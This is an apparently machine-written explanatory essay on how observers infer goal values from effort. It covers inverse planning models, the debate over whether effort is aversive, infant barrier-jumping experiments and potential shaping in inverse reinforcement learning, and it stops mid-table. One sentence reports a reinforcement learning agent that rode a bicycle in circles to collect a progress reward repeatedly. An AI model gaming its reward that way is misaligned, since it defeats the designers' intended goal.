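# Effort as both cost and reward when goals are inferred from behavior

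## How goal values are inferred from the effort people spend

People judge what others want partly by how hard they work to get it. If a woman walks an hour to a café when her own building has a coffee machine, a neighbour will probably conclude that she loves that café's coffee. But she may instead like walking and care little about the café. Or the walk may have made the coffee taste better, so that she now values a cup she wouldn't have finished if someone had brought it to her desk.

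Psychologists and computer scientists have built formal models of the neighbour's reasoning, which they call inverse planning. These models assume that an agent plans sensibly and use Bayes' rule to infer its goals and values from its actions. Most are cost-only, meaning that effort can lower the worth of an action but never raise it. That assumption leads almost automatically to the neighbour's conclusion and excludes both rival accounts from the start.

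### From a choice back to a value

Inverse planning has two parts, as *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* explains. A forward model simulates how a roughly rational agent would act, given certain desires and beliefs. Bayesian inversion then runs the other way, from the action to the desires that probably caused it. The simplest forward model is

U = R − C

where U is the utility of an action and C is the cost of the effort it takes. R is the goal value: what reaching the outcome is worth to the agent, apart from anything felt or gained in getting there. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, give reward minus cost as the standard assumption and illustrate it with Alice, who walks past a Korean and a Lebanese food truck to reach a Mexican one. The nearer trucks would have cost her less effort, so an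 observer infers that she knew about the Mexican truck and preferred it.

Suppose the machine's coffee is worth 2 units to the woman and takes no effort, while the effort of the hour's walk subtracts 5 units from R, the value of the coffee she walks to. If she always picks the better option, she walks only when R − 5 is at least 2. Her neighbour can therefore infer from the walk that R is at least 7. The walk gives a minimum for R but no maximum, since she would set off whether she valued the coffee at 8 or 80.

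Real people are less consistent than that, so the models use softmax choice, a rule by which better options are chosen more often but not always:

P(a) = exp(β·U(a)) / Σ exp(β·U(a′))

The sum runs over all available actions a′, and β sets how reliably the agent picks the best one, from random choice at β = 0 to almost no errors at high β. With β = 1, a woman who values the café's coffee at 10 walks on about 95% of days, and one who values it at 4 walks on about 5%.

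The observer then applies Bayes' rule to the observed action A:

P(R, C | A) ∝ P(A | R, C) · P(R, C)

The last term is the prior, which is what the observer believed before seeing anything. If the neighbour thought values of 4 and 10 were equally likely and knew that the walk cost 5, seeing a single walk would raise her confidence that the value was 10 from 50% to about 95%.

A choice that takes more effort is more informative about a goal's value because it rules out more possible values. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) models a shopkeeper who watches a buyer walk to either an apple or an orange. The values of the two fruits sum to 10, and so do their distances from the buyer. If a buyer who makes no mistakes walks to an apple 7 steps away instead of an orange 3 steps away, the apple must be worth at least 7. If the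 distances are swapped, the same choice shows only that the apple is worth at least 3.

Other models infer which goal an agent has, not how much the goal is worth. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) applies the softmax rule to the estimated cost of the shortest path to a candidate goal, so a move that shortens the path to one goal is evidence for that goal. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) adds a prior in which a goal's probability is inversely proportional to the cost of reaching it, which makes nearby goals more likely.

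Machine learning researchers call this task inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which means finding a reward function that explains observed behavior. *On Learning Action Costs from Input Plans* (2024) credits the formulation to Ng and Russell in 2000 and notes that the costs of actions can be treated as the reward function to be learned. An IRL system may therefore combine R and C into a single set of numbers, which is convenient for prediction but makes it hard to determine R separately.

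### What more data can settle

A quantity is identifiable from some kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine its value. The woman's R is not identifiable from her walks alone. A woman with a goal value of 10 and a cost of 5 has a utility of 5, and so does a woman with a goal value of 7 and a cost of 2. Both walk equally often, so no amount of data on their walks would tell them apart. Choices that involve no walk would. If a colleague brings the café's coffee to the building and the woman chooses between the two cups there, her choice depends directly on how R compares with 2.

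Her consistency causes a similar difficulty. If she walks on 88% of days, her log-odds of walking are about 2. In the softmax model, the log-odds equal β times how much more she values the walk than the machine, so a β of 1 with a difference of 2 fits her choices as well as a β of 2 with a difference of 1. To fix the scale, an observer needs the options to include something of known value, such as money.

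*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) deals with agents who pay a cost to gather information before they choose. An analyst who knows either the agent's utility or the cost can reconstruct the other. An analyst who knows neither can't determine them, because arbitrary pairs of utility and cost can pass the tests of rational choice. Even a constant utility with zero cost passes, since an agent indifferent to everything could do anything. *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* notes the same limitation in its own model, which finds a reward distribution that explains the actions but is not guaranteed to be the true one.

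Misspecification is a separate problem that occurs when the observer's model of the agent doesn't match how the agent chooses. Suppose fatigue from the walk lowers the woman's utility by 5, pleasure from it raises her utility by 4, and the coffee is worth 4 to her. Walking then has a utility of 3 and using the machine has a utility of 2, so with β = 1 she walks on about 73% of days. An observer who knows about the fatigue but not the pleasure needs a goal value of 8 to explain that frequency. This estimate is too high by 4, the value of the omitted pleasure, and more data would only make the observer more confident in it.

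Softmax noise does not prevent this error. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* acknowledges that the rule can account for non-systematic deviations from the best choice, but a liking for walking biases choices in the same direction every morning. Mismatches can also make the estimate of R too low. In two treadmill experiments with 46 participants, *A computational account of why more valuable goals seem to require more effortful actions* found that people estimated a route's energy cost as higher when it carried a larger payment, even though the researchers had paired routes and payments at random. Someone who overestimates the effort in this way may turn down a goal she values, and an observer who uses the true cost will underestimate how much she values it.

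Researchers can sometimes repair a misspecified model by adding the missing term, as Chen and colleagues did for social discomfort. At a crowded conference, a person may take the long way to the water station to avoid squeezing past strangers, and a model that counts only physical effort doesn't explain the detour well. Chen and colleagues split the cost C into effort and discomfort, with discomfort shrinking as two people become more intimate. The enlarged model captured people's inferences across six experiments with 1,554 participants. A liking for effort would need a term with the opposite sign, because discomfort is still a cost.

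### Enjoying the work and prizing the result

Effort enjoyment is value the agent gets from exerting itself, whatever the outcome. Effort-raised valuation is an increase in how much an outcome is valued, caused by the effort spent on it. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018), in *The Effort Paradox*, write the two as different equations. For enjoyment, the value of effort is its reward minus its cost, and both arrive while the agent is working. Writing E for that reward and e for the amount of effort gives

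U = R − C(e) + E(e)

Raised valuation multiplies the outcome's reward R by (1 + w·e), where e is the effort spent and w is the weight a person gives to effort. This also amplifies bad outcomes, so a loss after hard work feels worse than a loss after none.

Which inferences go wrong depends on when effort raises the value of a goal. Most of the evidence for this increase concerns effort already spent, as in the IKEA effect, people's tendency to value furniture more when they have assembled it themselves. If the woman did not foresee that the walk would improve the coffee, her decision to set out reflects her original R, and the neighbour can infer R from it in the usual way. The error comes later, when the neighbour treats her praise of the coffee, or the price she would pay for a second cup, as a measure of what the coffee was worth to her before the walk.

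If she did foresee the bonus, it is already part of the utility on which she acts. Suppose w·e is 0.5 for an hour's walk. She now sets out whenever 1.5R − 5 is at least 2, which requires an R of only about 4.7, while a cost-only observer still infers 7. People do seem to anticipate this kind of bonus. Inzlicht and colleagues describe experiments in which people gave more to a charity when the fundraiser was a five-mile run than when it was a picnic, before anyone had run.

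Someone may take a long walk to a café because they enjoy walking or because they anticipate a bonus from the coffee, but risk affects these two motives differently. Suppose the café is open only with probability p. The person enjoys the walk either way, so enjoyment still contributes E. The bonus comes only with the coffee, so its expected size falls to p·w·e·R. Inzlicht and colleagues draw the same contrast and propose separating the two by varying incentives and how much rewards depend on performance. In 2018, they judged that there was more evidence that effort makes people value its products more than that people value effort itself.

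For many purposes enjoyment and cost can go into one quantity, the net effort function:

N(e) = C(e) − E(e), so that U = R − N(e)

N can be positive or negative, and it can change sign as effort increases. If the cost of walking grows as the square of the hours and the enjoyment as twice the hours, N is negative for any walk under two hours and lowest at one. This woman would walk for an hour even with no coffee at the end. Beyond two hours, N is positive and the walk is a net cost. Marcowski, Białaszek and Winkielman (2025), in *Effort can have positive, negative, and nonmonotonic impacts on outcome value*, found similar variety in individual choices. More effort raised the value of an outcome for some participants and lowered it for others. For a third group, a little effort raised the value and a lot lowered it.

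An observer who is uncertain about cost can discover a negative N only if her prior allows for one. The system in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) infers goals and cost functions together because some people prefer to do more of the work themselves and others less. It starts with four candidate cost functions, all equally probable. In each one, waiting costs 0.6 and every other action costs 1 or 2, so no amount of evidence could lead the system to infer that the work is a benefit to someone. If the neighbour has a wider prior, and thinks the walk is equally likely to have a net cost of 5 or a net gain of 3, one walk raises her confidence in the high coffee value from 50% to about 65%, compared with 95% under the cost-only model.

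### Whether effort is aversive at all

How much probability the prior should give to a negative N depends on a dispute in psychology. The older position is the law of less work, which Clark Hull set out in 1943. Given several equally rewarded ways to the same end, he wrote, an organism will "gradually learn to choose the less laborious behavior sequence". Rats learn to avoid the more demanding arm of a maze, and people accept smaller rewards to avoid hard tasks. In a memory test called the N-back, a person watches a stream of letters and reports whether each matches the one a set number of places earlier. Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026) report in *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?* that people give up money, and even choose physical pain, to avoid the test's hardest levels.

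They also find no agreement on why thinking has a cost. One proposal is that the cost of a task is the value of the best alternative use of the same mental capacity. If so, C depends on what else the person could be doing, which an observer often won't know.

Inzlicht and colleagues accept the evidence that effort is costly but also cite evidence that it can be rewarding, a combination they call a paradox. Many animal species will work for food when identical food is available free, which is called contra-freeloading and is a direct exception to Hull's law. Some people score high on need for cognition, a stable tendency to seek out and enjoy hard thinking. Effort can also acquire value through learning. In a 1979 experiment by Robert Eisenberger and colleagues, five rats earned food by running an alley five times and five others by running it once. The rats trained on the harder task later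 worked harder at pressing a lever. This result measures only behavior, and the rats may only have come to mind the work less. *The pleasure of effort* (2025) provides more direct evidence about feeling. After people had received rewards that depended on their effort, the researchers recorded activity in a facial muscle during a later unpaid task. On hard trials, that activity correlated with the pleasure people reported.

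David, Vassena and Bijleveld (2024), in *The Unpleasantness of Thinking*, used a much larger dataset to examine how effort feels. They gathered 358 tasks, done by 4,670 people, from studies that used the NASA Task Load Index, a short questionnaire that people fill in after a task. One item asks how hard they had to work, and another how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they felt. Across tasks, each extra point of effort on a 100-point scale came with 0.85 points more negative feeling. The link held for students and experienced professionals, and for tasks with and without feedback or autonomy. Of the 15 characteristics that David and colleagues checked, only whether a study came from Asia made a significant difference; the link was weaker in those studies.

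David and colleagues suggest that the millions of people who play chess enjoy it "despite the effort, not because of it", since winning and a sense of mastery outweigh the strain. Even if they are right, the cost-only inference will overestimate the value of winning. Players gain the feeling of mastery in getting to the goal, so it falls outside R, and an observer who explains their long hours by the value of winning wrongly counts mastery as part of that value.

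The correlation is large and consistent enough to be hard to dismiss, but its meaning is open. David and colleagues compared averages for whole tasks, and a correlation between averages need not hold within one person. Nobody had manipulated effort, either. Most participants received the same pay however hard their task was, so those with harder tasks may have felt underpaid. Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, also object that the questionnaire's effort item captures the difficulty of a task more than the intensity of thinking, and that the sample may have lacked thinking that people start of their own accord. *Measuring subjective mental effort as an aversive and enjoyable phenomenon* (2025) provides experimental support for the objection about wording. In that study, 902 people read demanding passages and then rated both the effort the task required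 and the effort they had put in. Required effort was associated with unpleasant feelings, and invested effort with pleasant ones.

André, Baumeister and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do people really avoid effort?* that people avoid wasted effort, which achieves nothing or takes more than it returns, and that effort is not inherently aversive. Nathalie André gives the main evidence in Neuroscience News' *Humans Avoid Wasted Effort Rather Than Exertion*. Infants show no spontaneous aversion to effort, and ten-month-olds who have watched an adult persevere try harder themselves. Children of about six smile more after succeeding at a difficult task than at an easy one. Among adults, busy people are happier than idle people, even when they had no choice about being busy.

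André's conclusion that none of this would be possible if effort were aversive is too strong. People smile after a hard success when the work is already over, and Inzlicht and colleagues describe accounts in which a reward feels better because the effort before it was unpleasant. The finding about busy people is better evidence that people enjoy effort, although activity may also relieve boredom. André and colleagues are also closer to Hull on choice than their thesis suggests. They compare effort to money, which people spend readily when the purchase is worth it. But money spent is still a cost, and a preference for the least effortful path when rewards are equal follows from a positive C.

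Gendolla (2025), in *Affective Influences on the Intensity of Mental Effort*, summarises the theory behind their account, which is that effort rises with the difficulty of a task as long as success is possible and the goal justifies the work. In one experiment that David and colleagues describe, cardiovascular signs of effort rose from low to moderate to high difficulty and dropped when the task was impossible. When a task is possible and worth the work, the amount of effort therefore depends on its difficulty, and an observer can infer only that R is large enough to justify that effort.

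Part of the dispute comes from treating what people value as the same thing as what feels good. Winkielman and Jasko (2026), in *The Value of Effort in Actions and Thoughts*, separate value from valence, which is how pleasant an experience is at the moment. Difficulty can make an activity less pleasant while the person still values the effort because it serves a long-term goal. Someone who walks to the café for her health may dislike every hill and still choose the hilly route. Her N is negative, even though her facial expression and questionnaire answers would both suggest a cost. The effort-enjoyment term in the utility function therefore doesn't require the effort to feel enjoyable.

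Measured feelings are therefore an uncertain guide to the sign of N, but they can still be relevant to choice. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, people rated their effort and discomfort during a demanding memory task. Changes in the two ratings correlated at 0.46, though over the session effort tended to fall while discomfort tended to rise. Reported discomfort predicted whether people were willing to do the task again, but reported effort did not.

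## Infants watching an agent clear barriers

When ten-month-old infants see an agent work harder to reach one goal than another, they seem to expect it to prefer the goal that took more work. Liu, Ullman and colleagues found this in three experiments with 80 infants (*Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, 2017). In each experiment, the agent made some efforts and refused others. Because of those refusals, the ranking of the two goals holds even though a model that treats effort only as a cost misjudges how much the agent values each one.

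### The naive utility calculus

The experiments tested an idea that Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) present in *The Naïve Utility Calculus* as a general theory of how people understand each other. They propose that from infancy, people reason about others by inverse planning, with utility defined as reward minus cost. The theory describes how observers reason, and they write that it is "not a scientific account of how people act". They suspect that common sense oversimplifies, for instance by assuming that other people's costs are like our own.

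Some of the evidence for the theory comes from five-year-olds. In one experiment, a puppet chose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, and cookies over crackers when the cookies were closer. It had picked each treat once, but the children said that it preferred crackers. In another, two puppets took cookies from a low box and left the crackers on a high one. The children knew that one puppet preferred crackers and the other liked both equally. When the researchers asked which puppet couldn't climb, the children chose the one that preferred crackers, because only that puppet had a reason to climb. Adults' judgments fit the theory too. In *The naïve utility calculus*, a conference paper that preceded the review, a model that inferred costs and rewards together matched people's inferences better than a model that inferred only goals.

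The theory, as described in words, allows for effort that someone enjoys. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues note that an action can be rewarding and an outcome costly, so an observer can often divide the same behavior into costs and rewards in several ways. They assume that people treat actions as costly and outcomes as rewarding by default. People consider a reward in the action itself only when this default fails to explain what they see.

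Under that condition, observers don't infer enjoyment in most cases where the goal is visible. A high enough goal value can explain any climb, however steep, so the default holds and the observer has no reason to ask whether the climber likes climbing. The default works less well when an agent exerts itself with no visible goal, or ignores an easier way to reach the same goal. Infants may notice when an agent ignores an easier way. In an experiment that Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe, an adult lit up a toy with their head, and infants were more likely to copy this if the adult's hands had been free. The infants apparently inferred from this odd choice that using the head mattered to the adult.

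The formal model is narrower than the verbal theory because it attaches costs to actions and rewards to states of the world, so it could represent pleasure in acting only as a negative cost. *Bishop*, a Python package that infers costs and rewards from an agent's path across a map, has an option that puts extra prior probability on a cost of zero. Its guide describes no such option for costs below zero. The guide's sample configuration puts a 20% prior probability on a goal having zero reward, but no extra probability on an action having zero cost.

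### Barriers, ramps and gaps

In the first of Liu and colleagues' experiments, infants watched an animated circle with a square and a triangle. One of the other two shapes would jump and make a noise. The circle turned and started towards it, and a barrier fell in the way. The circle looked up at the top of the barrier, then either made a positive "Mmmm!" sound, backed up and jumped over, or made a neutral "Hmmm…" sound and went back to where it started.

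The circle jumped a low barrier to reach the square but refused a medium one. It jumped a medium barrier to reach the triangle but refused a tall one. It reached both targets equally often, made the same sounds about both, and took the same time over every jump, so only the barriers and the jumps they required differed.

After six trials of this, the circle stood on level ground, equally far from both targets, and went to one of them. Infants tend to look longer at unexpected events, so the researchers timed how long the infants watched each choice. They looked longer when the circle chose the square.

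A higher jump is also longer and faster, so the infants might have been responding to distance or speed. The second experiment used ramps of three different inclines and kept distance and speed equal, but the circle still had to climb higher for the triangle. In the third experiment, the circle jumped across gaps in the floor, and every jump had the same height.

| Obstacle | Infants | Looking time when the circle chose the square | Looking time when it chose the triangle | Effect size (standard deviations) |
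|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s | 0.50 |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s | 0.41 |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s | 0.40 |
| All three | 80 | 27.0 s | 21.6 s | 0.42 |

Each result was statistically significant, with p-values between 0.015 and 0.019, and the pooled result had a p-value below 0.001. The second and third experiments used one-tailed tests, which is reasonable because the researchers had predicted the direction in advance. They also preregistered the third experiment.

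Liu and colleagues then tried to explain these results, and those of earlier infant studies, with several computational models. One model used path length as the cost, but the paths up the ramps were equally long. Another measured reward by how often the agent chose a target, but the circle had chosen each target equally often. A third kept cost and reward separate, so an observer could not infer preference from effort. Each of these models failed to explain some of the findings (Liu, 2020, *Nature and origins of intuitive psychology in human infants*). Only the full model, which subtracts effort from reward, explained all of them.

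This comparison is good evidence that infants connect effort with preference, but weaker evidence that they use a cost-only model, because the competing models were all simpler than the full one. A model with an extra term for enjoyment would have predicted the same looking times.

Other evidence suggests that infants start by treating effort as a cost. In an earlier study that Liu describes, six-month-olds looked longer when an agent jumped much higher than it needed to over a low barrier. The jump would make sense if the agent liked jumping high, so the longer looking suggests that the infants did not assume this. It is less clear how infants understand cost. Liu suggests that they may think of it as bodily exertion or as physical work, meaning force applied over a distance. An infant who thinks of exertion as a feeling could later learn that some agents like it. Thinking of cost as physical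 work would not help with this, because a jump takes the same work whether or not the jumper enjoys it.

In the gap experiment, the cost probably included risk as well as effort. The infants had first seen a ball roll off the edge of each gap and shatter. When Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022), in *Dangerous Ground*, asked 19 adults about similar jumps, the width of the gap strongly affected the adults' judgments of how effortful the jump was and how likely it was to succeed. Someone who loves jumping might still dislike the thought of falling, so enjoyment may offset only part of the cost.

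### How far off the values can be

The circle is a cartoon with no real preferences, so the infants' inference can't be right or wrong. To see what an observer who treats effort only as a cost would get wrong about a real agent, suppose the low, medium and tall barriers take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort to clear, and the agent makes no mistakes and gets nothing from staying where it is. The agent jumps the low barrier for the square but refuses the medium one, so the observer puts the square's value between 1 and 2. By the same reasoning, the observer puts the triangle's value between 2 and 3.

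If the agent enjoys jumping enough to offset 80% of each jump's cost, the net costs of the three jumps are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The same choices then imply that the square is worth between 0.2 and 0.4 and the triangle between 0.4 and 0.6. An observer who ignores this enjoyment ranks the targets correctly but makes both values five times too large.

More barriers would not expose the mistake. If R is a target's true value and C the full cost of a jump, the agent's utility is R − 0.2C. The observer credits the agent with a value of 5R and a utility of 5R − C, which is exactly five times as large. The two utilities are always positive or negative together, so the observer correctly predicts every jump and every refusal. Softmax noise doesn't help either, because

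β(R − 0.2C) = (β/5)(5R − C)

An observer who doesn't know the agent's β can fit its choices perfectly by assuming the agent is five times less consistent than it is.

The mistake appears when the agent can get another reward without effort. Suppose the agent stands on level ground between the triangle and a reward worth 1. The observer thinks the triangle is worth at least 2 and predicts that the agent will choose it. But the triangle is worth at most 0.6, so the agent takes the other reward. The same problem arises with the scale of the woman's coffee preferences, which an observer can determine only with an option of known value.

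Liu and colleagues' final test offered no such option, and they claim only that infants rank the rewards. Longer looking shows which choice an infant found less likely, but not how much more the infant thought the triangle was worth. *AGENT* (2021), a benchmark for psychological reasoning in machines, includes trials based on these experiments, in which a model watches an agent accept some costs and refuse others and must then infer which goal the agent prefers. These trials have the same limit, because a system could pass them even if the values it assigned to the goals were five times too large.

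### Why the ranking survives

The ranking is safe because the agent faced the medium barrier for both targets. Let N(2) be the net effort of that jump, whatever mixture of strain and pleasure it involves. The agent jumped for the triangle, so the triangle's value exceeds N(2). It refused to jump for the square, so the square's value is less than N(2). Therefore

R(triangle) > N(2) > R(square)

The observer can reach this conclusion without knowing N(2). If the jump is exhausting, both values are higher, and if it's mostly fun, both are lower, but the triangle's is still greater. With softmax choice, the log-odds of jumping the medium barrier are β(R − N(2)) for each target. Subtracting the square's log-odds from the triangle's cancels the effort term and leaves β(R(triangle) − R(square)).

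The same argument applies to an agent that expects the effort to make a target more valuable. If a medium jump multiplies each target's value by the same factor, the more valuable target stays more valuable. The five-year-olds who watched the puppet relied on a similar comparison when they gave most weight to its choice at equal distances.

The agent's choices also limit the net effort function, N. The agent accepted the low barrier and refused the medium one for the same square, so N must be greater at the medium barrier than at the low one. If the square is worth anything to the agent, N(2) must also be positive, which means the agent does not enjoy medium jumps enough to make them for their own sake. The low jump could still be a net pleasure, because the agent never refused it.

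The ranking can fail if the agent enjoys the jump towards only one of the targets. Suppose its enjoyment of jumping towards the triangle offsets 0.8 of each unit of cost, as before, but it doesn't enjoy jumping towards the square. The agent makes the same choices, but the square is now worth more to it than the triangle.

| Who or what sets the values | Square | Triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-only observer | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 |
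| True values if the agent enjoys both jumps | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| True values if it enjoys only jumps towards the triangle | 1 to 2 | 0.4 to 0.6 |

This agent would surprise the observer by going to the square on level ground. Liu and colleagues' animations gave infants no reason to suspect such a difference, because the approaches to the two targets differed only in the size of the obstacle. Everyday behavior is rarely so well matched. Suppose the woman will walk an hour along a river to one café but refuses to walk an hour beside a motorway to another. The neighbour can't conclude from this that she prefers the first café's coffee. Tiredness could mislead an observer in the same way if the agent always came to one target rested and to the other after a long day.

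The refusals are as important as the jumps. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues point out that refusing a low cost shows that the goal's value must be small. Without the refusals, the infants would have seen only a low jump for the square and a medium jump for the triangle. A cost-only observer would then know that the square was worth at least 1 and the triangle at least 2, but the square could still be worth 9. If she had initially thought each value equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, she would put the chance that the triangle was worth more at only 56%. If she also knew that enjoyment offset 0.8 of each unit of cost, she would put it at 51%.

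An agent that liked medium jumps better than low ones could jump the higher barrier for the target it valued less. The agent's refusal to jump the medium barrier for the square rules this out, as long as it enjoys jumping equally in both directions. Its refusal to jump the tall barrier for the triangle sets an upper limit on the triangle's value but doesn't help rank the two targets.

### Effort that reveals value and effort that creates it

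Two explanations fit the circle's final choice on level ground. The circle may have worked hard for the triangle because it already valued the triangle more. Or it may have valued the two targets equally at first, and the harder jumps made the triangle more valuable to it, as the walk may have improved the woman's coffee. The final test can't distinguish between these explanations, because both predict that the circle will go to the triangle and therefore that infants will look longer when it goes to the square.

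The earlier refusals provide some evidence that the two targets already differed in value when the circle first faced the medium barrier for each. If they had been equally valuable, an agent that made no mistakes would have jumped for both or for neither. *Dangerous Ground* used the same design with trenches of different depths. In one of its two sequences, the agent first made the easier jump for the lower-value target, then refused the medium trench for that target, and then jumped the medium trench for the other. If effort had created the value, the first jump should have put the lower-value target ahead, because the agent had done nothing yet for the other.

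Refusals that come after jumps also limit how much value the jumps can have added. In the barrier example with a cost-only agent, the square had to be worth more than 1 when the agent first jumped for it. It was still worth less than 2 when the agent later refused the medium barrier, so the jumps can't have added more than 1 unit.

But effort could still create the whole difference in value if the agent makes one mistake. Suppose both targets start at 1.6, and the first jump for each adds 0.25 per unit of effort. The agent should refuse the medium barrier for both, but the first time it jumps for the triangle anyway. The triangle is now worth 2.1, which justifies a medium jump from then on, while a low jump raises the square to only 1.85. Every later choice matches what the infants saw. The agent might also have worked for the triangle before the film began. So the refusals are good evidence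 that the values differed before most of the jumps the infants watched, but they don't show where the difference came from. To find that out, an observer would need to see the agent choose on level ground before it had made any effort, or have someone else assign the effort at random.

*Dangerous Ground* varied only the depth of the trenches an agent jumped over and kept the jumps physically identical. Thirteen-month-olds still inferred that the agent preferred the target for which it had risked the deeper fall. Because the jumps were identical, extra exertion could not have created that preference. The result doesn't exclude every account in which the cost creates the value, since facing danger might itself make a goal seem more valuable, but it does show that infants of this age can infer a preference from a cost other than effort.

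### Later tests

In the trench study, another 102 infants, all ten months old, did not consistently succeed on the same tasks. Infants of that age had succeeded when the obstacle required more effort. Liu, Pepe and colleagues had expected danger to be harder for them because they have little experience of walking and falling.

*Do Infants Think That Agents Choose What's Best?* (Schlingloff, Tatone and colleagues, 2020) posed a more direct challenge. If ten-month-olds understand choices as reward minus effort, they should expect an agent to take more of a good thing when it requires no more effort, and to take whichever of two identical things requires less. The researchers tested both predictions.

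In the first experiment, 24 infants watched an agent repeatedly choose a banana over a strawberry, or the reverse. The agent then chose between one piece of its preferred fruit and three. The infants looked longer when it took three pieces (19.3 seconds) than when it took one (15.0 seconds), which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. The difference narrowly missed significance on a standard test. In the second experiment, an agent that had jumped both high and low walls to get bananas chose between two identical bananas, one behind each wall. The infants looked slightly longer when it jumped the high wall, but the difference was not significant. Another 24 infants, who watched the same events without sound, looked longer when it jumped the low wall, but this difference was not significant either.

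Schlingloff and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that infants of this age don't compare the options and only note the goal that the agent pursues. If so, they may infer a preference from effort without a full theory of utility. The other is that the infants did compare the bananas, but decided that the one behind the high wall must be better because the agent had made the effort to jump for it. This inference would then be so strong that infants apply it even to two bananas that look the same. The second explanation would also make the theory hard to test, because an observer who can always raise the estimated reward, R, to fit the effort will never see a choice as irrational.

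By 14 months, infants seem to expect an agent to save effort. In *Better Together*, they looked for an average of 10.3 seconds when an agent took the harder of two ways to achieve the same goal, and 8.1 seconds when it took the easier one. Because the goal was the same, the infants could less easily explain the harder choice by a better reward.

Neither Schlingloff and colleagues nor Liu, Pepe and colleagues repeated the original barrier experiment with ten-month-olds. Results from related infant research are a reason to want a large independent replication. A 2007 study found that infants prefer a character who helps another climb a hill to one who gets in the way. In *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers*, 37 laboratories tested 1,018 infants. Of the 567 they could include, 49% preferred the helper. Liu and colleagues found their result with three different obstacles, which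 gives it better support than a single small study would, but the same group ran all three experiments and none had more than 32 infants.

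## A hiker's route in inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) systems usually learn from far more behavior than an infant sees in six trials. But a system that treats effort only as a cost will still misjudge what people value if all of that behavior takes the same kind of effort, as the example of a hypothetical hiker can show.

On free days the hiker either climbs a nearby mountain or stays at home, which is worth 0. The strain of the climb costs 3 units, the enjoyment of climbing is worth 2, and being at the summit is worth 2. Climbing therefore has a utility of

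U = R − C + E = 2 − 3 + 2 = 1

and the hiker climbs. A cost-only learner that knows about the strain but not the enjoyment concludes that the summit is worth more than 3. Now suppose a landslide closes the path, and the only way up is a cable car with a fare that costs the hiker 2.5 units. The learner predicts that the hiker will pay. In truth the ride has a utility of 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so the hiker stays at home. When both the path and the cable car are open, the learner expects the hiker to ride, because 2.5 is less than 3, but the hiker walks.

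In the softmax model with β = 1, the hiker climbs on 73% of free days, which the learner can explain only by giving the summit a value of 4. It then predicts that the hiker will take the cable car on 82% of the days when the path is closed, but the true figure is 38%.

### Enjoyment that route choices can't reveal

IRL describes the outing as a series of states (where the hiker is) and actions (what the hiker does next). Each step brings a reward, and a discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which rewards one can add to such a problem without changing the best policy. Their answer is now called potential shaping:

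r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before action a, s′ is the state after it, and the potential Φ assigns a number to every state. An addition of this form leaves the best policy unchanged for any choice of Φ, and no other kind of addition is guaranteed to do so unless one knows more about the environment.

Ng and his co-authors were interested in training. Designers often add rewards to help an agent learn faster, but this sometimes backfires. One agent learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for progress towards its goal, so it rode in circles and collected the reward repeatedly. The same theorem limits what IRL can infer from behavior. If two reward functions differ only by a potential, they lead to the same behavior, so observing it can't show which one the agent has.

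Suppose the mountain is 600 metres high, γ is 1, and only the way up counts. Every 300 metres the hiker gains on foot brings 1 unit of enjoyment, and every 300 metres lost takes 1 unit away. The potential is then the height divided by 300. Added up along a route, its terms cancel:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Total enjoyment depends only on where the route starts and ends, so every footpath from the valley to the summit brings 2 units of enjoyment, however much it rises and falls. A learner that ignores the enjoyment and values the summit at 4 will correctly predict the hiker's choice between any two footpaths.

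A service can recommend good routes without knowing whether people like the hilltop or the climb. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys IRL together with a branch of economics that also infers preferences from sequences of choices. One of its examples is Google Maps, where researchers used 110 million trips to learn how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. A company considering building a cable car would need to know whether people like the hilltop or the climb.

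### Options that do reveal it

The cable car separates the value of the summit from the effort of the climb, because a hiker who enjoys gaining height on foot gets none of that enjoyment from the ride. Varying the fare measures each. The hiker would rather ride than stay at home at any fare below 2, the goal value R, and would rather ride than walk at any fare below 1, the net effort N of the climb. A cost-only learner predicts thresholds of 4 and 3 instead. If the hiker enjoyed gaining height by any means, the ride would bring that enjoyment too, and the learner would correctly count it as part of the summit's value.

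Needless climbing can also reveal enjoyment, but only some kinds of it. Suppose a second footpath follows a ridge, with an extra 300 metres of ascent and an equal descent before it reaches the summit. The ascent adds 1.5 units of strain and the descent adds none. The extra climb adds enjoyment only if going down doesn't cancel the pleasure of going up.

| Option | Utility if the hiker enjoys every metre climbed | Utility if the hiker enjoys only net height gained on foot | Cost-only prediction |
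|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ridge path | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cable car, fare 2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

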